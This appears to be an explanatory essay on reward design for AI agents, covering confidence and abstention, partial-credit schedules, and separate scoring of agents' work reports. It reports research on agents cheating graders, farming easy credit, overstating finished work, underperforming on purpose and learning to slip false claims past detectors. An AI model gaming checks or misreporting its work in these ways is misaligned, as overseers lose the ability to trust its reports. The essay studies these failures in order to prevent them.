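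A model's confidence could predict abstention better than correctness simply because the model withholds answers below some confidence level. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but was almost useless for predicting correctness. In Gemma 4, changing an internal signal linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

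This is a serious problem for anyone who applies a threshold to an ordinary model's stated confidence, but less clearly one for RLCR, which ties the stated number to whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, training with RLCR raised the share of right answers ranked above wrong ones from 54% to 69%. Reasoning before giving the rating may also help. The confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* forbids it, while RLCR's analysis step cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.09 to 0.03. Running Kumaran's test on a model trained with RLCR would show whether its confidence still contains a separate signal of commitment.

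### When the attempt itself does harm

A program can withhold a wrong quiz answer before anyone sees it, but it can't reverse an agent's action once the agent has deleted a database or sent an email. For an agent, "always attempt the task" is therefore safe only if the attempt happens in a disposable copy of the system and the program controls whether to apply the result afterwards. Even then, the isolation can fail, as it did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

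The developer could ask the agent for its confidence before it acts and block the attempt if the confidence is too low. But then the forecast affects the outcome, and the standard theory assumes it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces that assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and proves that ordinary proper rules generally fail without it. If the agent says 20% and the developer blocks the attempt, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so there is nothing to score. If blocked attempts earn a fixed reward, that reward is an abstention credit, and the agent can earn it by understating its chances. During training, the developer can avoid this by running every attempt in a disposable copy of the environment, whatever confidence the agent states.

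Requiring an attempt also doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a task is impossible and a cheat would get past the grader half the time. At $\alpha=2$, an agent that fails and honestly reports zero confidence scores 1, while one that cheats and reports 50% scores 1.75 on average. Cheating would average only 0.75 under the Brier score alone, so the term added to reward effort also rewards cheating that gets past the grader. An extra penalty for detected cheating would have to exceed 1.5 to make honesty score higher. Without such a penalty, the agent learns to report its chance of passing the grader, which may be very different from the chance that its work is right.

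### Tasks with many parts

Unlike a quiz answer, a long task can succeed in some parts and fail in others, so a single confidence score for the whole task doesn't show the user which parts to check. Suppose an agent makes ten changes to a program, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. An agent that submits work only when it is at least 80% confident would then withhold everything, probably including nine or ten good changes. If all ten changes depend on the same reading of the instructions, the chance that they are all right could be as high as 95%.

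The agent could state a confidence for each part, but averaging the scores can weaken its incentive to work. For example, a task might have ten parts, each with a 50% chance of being right, and a round of checking might have a one-in-ten chance of settling each part. If the agent bets on every part and earns its average score, checking adds 0.05 to its expected score. If it checks first and then bets on a single part of its choice, checking adds about 0.33, because it will probably have settled at least one part. Li and colleagues prove that this advantage can grow in proportion to the number of parts. They developed the idea to make students read carefully when grading one another's work. A user who needs a reliable confidence for every part would learn little from a single bet.

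In Bacon and colleagues' model, a worker can divide a task into pieces and make a separate prediction for each. Workers are more inclined to do this when the pieces' completion times are correlated, since finishing one then helps them predict the next. An agent could likewise revise its confidence after each stage. But the developer should probably fix the stages in advance. If every correct piece earns $\alpha$ plus a confidence score, an agent that chooses its own pieces can raise its reward by splitting off trivial ones.

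## Scoring partly finished work and the report that comes with it

A developer can also score a long task part by part, so an agent that finishes most of it gets more reward than one that finishes none. Work counts as partially complete if the grader has verified some of its parts and the agent accurately reports what remains.

### Three ways to score seven parts out of ten

Suppose a task has ten parts of equal value. The agent has done the seven easy ones. The last three are hard and depend on the same idea, so it will solve all three or none, and the effort of trying lowers its payoff by 0.1. If the agent falsely claims to have finished and the grader detects it, the agent loses 0.5 and gets nothing for the seven parts.

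| | All-or-nothing | Proportional, $k/10$ | Squared, $(k/10)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for seven parts, honestly reported | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Further reward for the last three | 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Trying them is worthwhile if the chance of success is above | 10% | 33% | 20% |
| Honesty beats claiming all ten if the detection probability is above | 67% | 20% | 34% |

Like the abstention credit, the reward for finishing seven of ten parts has to fall within a permissible range. If it is too low, the agent lies about the rest, and if it is too high, the agent stops early. An agent with a 25% chance of solving the hard parts quits under proportional credit but keeps working under squared credit. However, an honest report earns 0.70 under proportional credit and only 0.49 under squared credit. If the grader detects only a quarter of false claims, claiming all ten parts earns about 0.63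 on average, so the agent gains by lying under squared credit but not under proportional credit.

Squared credit also gives an agent little reason to start. The first of ten parts adds 0.01 to the reward and the last adds 0.19. If each easy part takes effort equivalent to 0.02 of reward, an agent that can do only two parts gains nothing by doing them.

Under GRPO, normalisation makes the three schedules identical if every attempt in a group either stops at seven parts or finishes all ten. The schedules differ when the results are more varied, such as when one of eight attempts finishes, four stop at seven parts and three achieve nothing.

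| Advantage of an attempt that | All-or-nothing | Proportional | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes all ten parts | 2.65 | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| Stops at seven | −0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Achieves nothing | −0.38 | −1.25 | −1.13 |

All-or-nothing scoring discourages work with seven good parts as much as work with none. The other two schedules make the agent more likely to stop at seven, which helps while it is still learning the easy parts but may later slow its progress on the hard ones.

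### Partial credit in training experiments

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of the three schedules. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on programming-contest problems, changing the reward but not the training data. Their squared reward counts only the tests that a program passes before its first failure, so a program can't earn credit for easy tests scattered through the list. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench.

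| Reward | 167 problems from late 2024 to January 2025 | 175 problems from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Squared credit came first on both sets, but it beat linear credit by only three or four problems on each. The gap between linear and all-or-nothing credit was about twice as large.

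A second experiment found no such benefit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all-or-nothing credit with credit proportional to the share of tests passed. Each cell shows the all-or-nothing result, then the proportional one.

| Model, trained with GRPO | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
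| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6% → 40.9% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% → 44.2% | 59.1% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9% → 22.8% | 30.5% → 28.8% |

Proportional credit made the first model learn faster at the start, but the advantage disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help reliably, and neither did switching to all-or-nothing credit after the first third of training.

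The problem was that partial scores often favored the wrong attempts, not that too few attempts had them. Nearly half of the attempts in the groups that affected training did. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed and had a larger model sort the failures into near misses and wrong approaches. On 57% of the problems, proportional credit made at least one wrong approach more likely and at least one near miss less likely. In one case, a program whose method was far too slow passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and it earned more than a program with the right method and a small bug.

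Passing a test is not the same as completing part of the task. Seven working parts of a larger project may be useful on their own, while a program that passes 84% of its tests may have to be thrown away. This doesn't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, because Fu and colleagues also scored tests. But they stopped counting at the first failure, and in much of their training data the model had to improve its own earlier program. Either difference could help explain the disagreement.

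Milestones are closer to real parts of a task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a program can detect that an agent has picked up an object or heated it. Late in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model there with ordinary GRPO, 39% of its attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task and earned nothing. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for the steps leading up to each milestone, with more for the steps closest to it. It compared each stretch of work only with other attempts that had reached the same milestone, so a later failure didn't count against a good start.

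| Success rate | GRPO | With milestone rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 91.4% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks only | 53.5% | 92.9% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.8% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 21.1% | 45.3% |

Most of the gain depended on choosing real milestones. With milestones at random points, success on ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely above GRPO.

Wang and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing comparison between whole attempts alongside the milestone rewards. When they removed it, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below ordinary GRPO, because the agent learned actions that reached milestones but ruined the task. On WebShop, where reaching a milestone usually brings the agent closer to the right purchase, success fell only to 67.9%. The whole-task comparison also counts an agent that stops at a milestone as having failed, which makes the milestone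 reward less of an incentive to quit.

Many tasks have no ready-made list of milestones. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer one from attempts at the task, starting with the situations that successful attempts passed through. Some are incidental, like a room an agent happens to cross, and the researchers found that rewarding all of them adds noise. They therefore give a situation more weight if the attempts that reached it succeeded more often than the rest. They also check whether the step into it did better than other steps from the same starting point.

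None of these experiments rewarded the agent for honestly reporting unfinished work, so they provide evidence about how partial credit affects learning but not about whether it makes agents more truthful.

### How agents farm easy parts

Partial credit fails most clearly when an agent can earn it without making progress. In *Agnostics* (2025), researchers gave a small Qwen model a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but produced the wrong output, and 1 for a program that passed every test. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It ended up solving fewer problems than a comparison model.

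*SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a more generous scale. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests, so a program that just prints "0" would score 0.6. If a real attempt takes effort equivalent to 0.1 points and also scores 0.6 when it fails, it is worthwhile only if the agent has more than a 25% chance of passing every test. The scale makes sense for a model whose programs mostly crash, since that model has to learn to write ones that run. A developer could use it for that stage and drop it once most programs run.

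An agent that can define the parts can raise its credit even more easily by splitting the easy ones. If it splits each of the seven easy parts in two, it has finished 14 parts out of 17, and its proportional credit rises from 0.70 to 0.82. Splitting each into ten raises the credit to 0.96. Squaring the credit doesn't prevent this, since ten-way splitting still raises it from 0.49 to 0.92. The developer therefore has to fix the parts and their weights before the attempt starts.

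*The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator agent for large projects that turns a project's specification into a checklist, checks the finished code against it and reports the share of items that pass. Early versions gave inflated scores because the evaluator read the code without running it, or tested individual functions in a project that couldn't start. Sometimes it fixed the coding agent's bugs before scoring the code, or excused a failed test. After the Qwen Team rewrote its instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four versions of a project 67% of the time, up from 58% with an early set.

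The checklist items also differ in importance, so the evaluator gives an overall score as well. The team prefers that score and reports that it matches the projects' original tests much better than the pass share does. But the difference was small with the final instructions (a correlation of 0.60 for the overall score and 0.56 for the pass share), and the pass share did better with the first three sets of instructions.

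### Why the report needs its own mark

Verification can show that part of the work is good, but not whether the agent described the work truthfully. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* shows how often agents' reports don't match their work. It uses cases from real conversations between developers and coding agents in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The researchers could classify 339 of these claims, each under one or more types.

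| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating what the work achieved | 69.3% | A plugin passed a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung. |
| Misreporting what happened | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported 14. |
| Giving a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence that it had not traced to any component. |
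| Crediting work to the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as part of a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

In most of these examples the agent had done real work. The to-do files existed, the plugin passed its test, and someone had written the fix. Checking only the work would reward all of it, while accepting the report as accurate would give too much credit.

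Cases that users noticed can't show how common the problem is, so the study also checked a sample of 435 work reports against the agents' records. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may be different in companies. In the cases that users challenged, sorting out the problem took another 4.3 user messages on average. The agents' recorded working time averaged about 13 minutes, with a median of under 6.

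The authors suggest basing task credit only on the work, regardless of what the agent writes about it, and marking the report separately. An evaluator would test such a scheme by keeping the work fixed and varying the report. In the ten-part task, for example, the report mark could be the share of parts whose status the agent states correctly.

| Report on seven finished parts | Task credit | Report mark |
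|---|---|---|
| "All ten parts work." | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| "Seven parts work. The last three don't." | 0.70 | 1 |
| "I can't be sure that any of this works." | 0.70 | 0 |

The overcautious report matters because an agent could otherwise avoid every false claim by claiming nothing. In one conversation, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but for one of them it had only prepared the code. A good correction removes only that place from the list. Withdrawing the whole list would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know which tooltips had been added. In practice, a developer would probably deduct more for a false claim of success than this simple mark does, because such a claim usually does more harm than needless doubt.

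When the work and the report are marked separately, claiming to have finished all ten parts no longer raises the task credit, so the detection thresholds in the first table no longer matter. This works only if the grader can verify each part without relying on the report. If it can, those checks also show whether the report's claims about each part are true, so marking the claims takes almost no extra checking. Claims about how the agent did the work, such as having read every file, still need a separate check. In OverclaimBench, most agents that left files unread hid that they had done so.

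Nobody has yet tested this proposal in training, but there is some evidence that training can improve how agents behave when they fail. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team labelled the user feedback in about 125,000 conversations between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, then trained a model towards the responses that users liked and away from those they rejected. On tasks that the model failed to solve, another model scored its communication 27% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. On solved tasks, no aspect of its behaviour improved by more than 7%. The model trained on feedback also solved more tasks, so some of the difference may come from comparing different sets of failures.

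### OpenAI's confessions

In a December 2025 paper on "confessions", OpenAI researchers described training a model with a separate reward for honest reporting. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether it did, and notes any doubts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. The model keeps the reward its answer earned, even if it confesses to cheating.

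In a follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect the model not to cheat on the confession too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating on the task earns more. But even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

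One test of this argument used a judge that was deliberately weak at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence for the argument, although the truth is unusually easy to state when the task is counting words.

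*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the original research, reports that OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran 12 evaluations. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. The next table covers five tests of hallucination. The published figures don't account for about 5% of replies.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
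| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to a hallucination in about a fifth of the replies that didn't contain one. Those false confessions resemble the overcautious report above, and a developer who counted only missed confessions wouldn't see them.

Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to leave a fault out of its confession if it had been confused than if it had cheated on purpose. An agent that wrongly believes its patch works will therefore probably confess nothing and report that the patch works. On one test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse with training, but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring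 well.

Confessions also leave the reward for cheating in place. Cancelling that reward when the model confesses would undo the training in honesty. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, an honest confession earns 0.5, and a false confession earns the same 0.5 if it gets past the judge, which happens half the time. If confessing cancels the task reward, an honest model earns 0.5 and a lying one earns 1.25 on average. If the model keeps the task reward, honesty earns 1.5 and lying still earns 1.25. The developer can safely use confessions to find faults in the grader and fix them for later training, as long as the model doesn't lose reward for having confessed.

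### What happens when the two marks meet

The simplest way to combine the two marks is to add them, but then the agent can trade one for the other. Suppose the agent that has done seven parts gets proportional credit, plus 0.5 if its report is fully accurate. If it stops, it can easily describe what it did, and it earns 1.20. If it carries on, it has a 50% chance of solving the last three parts, but the effort subtracts 0.1 and the chance of a fully accurate report falls to 80%. Carrying on then earns 1.15 on average, so the agent stops. With task credit alone it would have carried on, because that averages 0.75 after subtracting effort, compared with 0.70 for stopping.

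Adding the marks together also removes information that GRPO could use. An attempt with seven finished parts and a false report earns 0.70 plus nothing. One with two finished parts and an accurate report earns 0.20 plus 0.50. Both total 0.70, so they get the same advantage, although the first needs a better report and the second needs more work. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that this happens whenever a developer adds several rewards before normalising them. An easy reward can also crowd out a harder one. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that a reward for correct formatting can dominate the total early in training and dilute the reward for accuracy. An accurate report of very little work may be as easy to learn as correct formatting.

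*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which lets training tell such attempts apart. But if the developer applies the sum to the whole attempt, the report's mark still affects the reward for the work. Separate normalisation can make this worse. If seven of eight reports are perfect and one contains a small slip, the report with the slip gets an advantage of about −2.6, and training also discourages the work behind it, however good that work was.

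The cleaner solution is to apply the task reward only to the tokens the agent produced while working, and the report mark only to the tokens of the report. An agent that does nothing earns no task credit, whatever it writes. Its report scores higher if it says "I did nothing" than if it claims success, but that reward doesn't make doing nothing any more likely. An agent that works hard and fails can admit it without losing any reward. The separation isn't perfect, because the same weights produce both the work and the report, so training on one can still affect the other.

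It also doesn't give the agent a reason to stop working on a hopeless task. Partial credit or an abstention credit would still have to provide one, within the same limits as before.

The report mark also depends on how accurately a program checks the claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* introduces a detector that compares each claim with the record of the work. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Those figures come from agents that had not been trained against the detector. An agent trained on its verdicts could learn to phrase false claims like the 13% it missed.

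The agent could also learn pointless habits from the detector's false alarms. In one case, an agent reported that an installation had created a file. The detector flagged the report because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the installation routinely creates it. An agent could avoid such flags by checking everything, but this would waste the user's time.

Models have already learned to exploit similar checkers. When the Qwen Team used a judge that read the code of web pages without operating them, the model in training wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the pages didn't have this problem, because it scored what the pages did. A claim checker can likewise rerun a command that the agent says succeeded, instead of judging how convincing the report sounds. For claims that it can't check this way, a developer could keep a second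 detector out of training and watch whether it begins to disagree with the checker, as Hochberg suggests for monitors of cheating.
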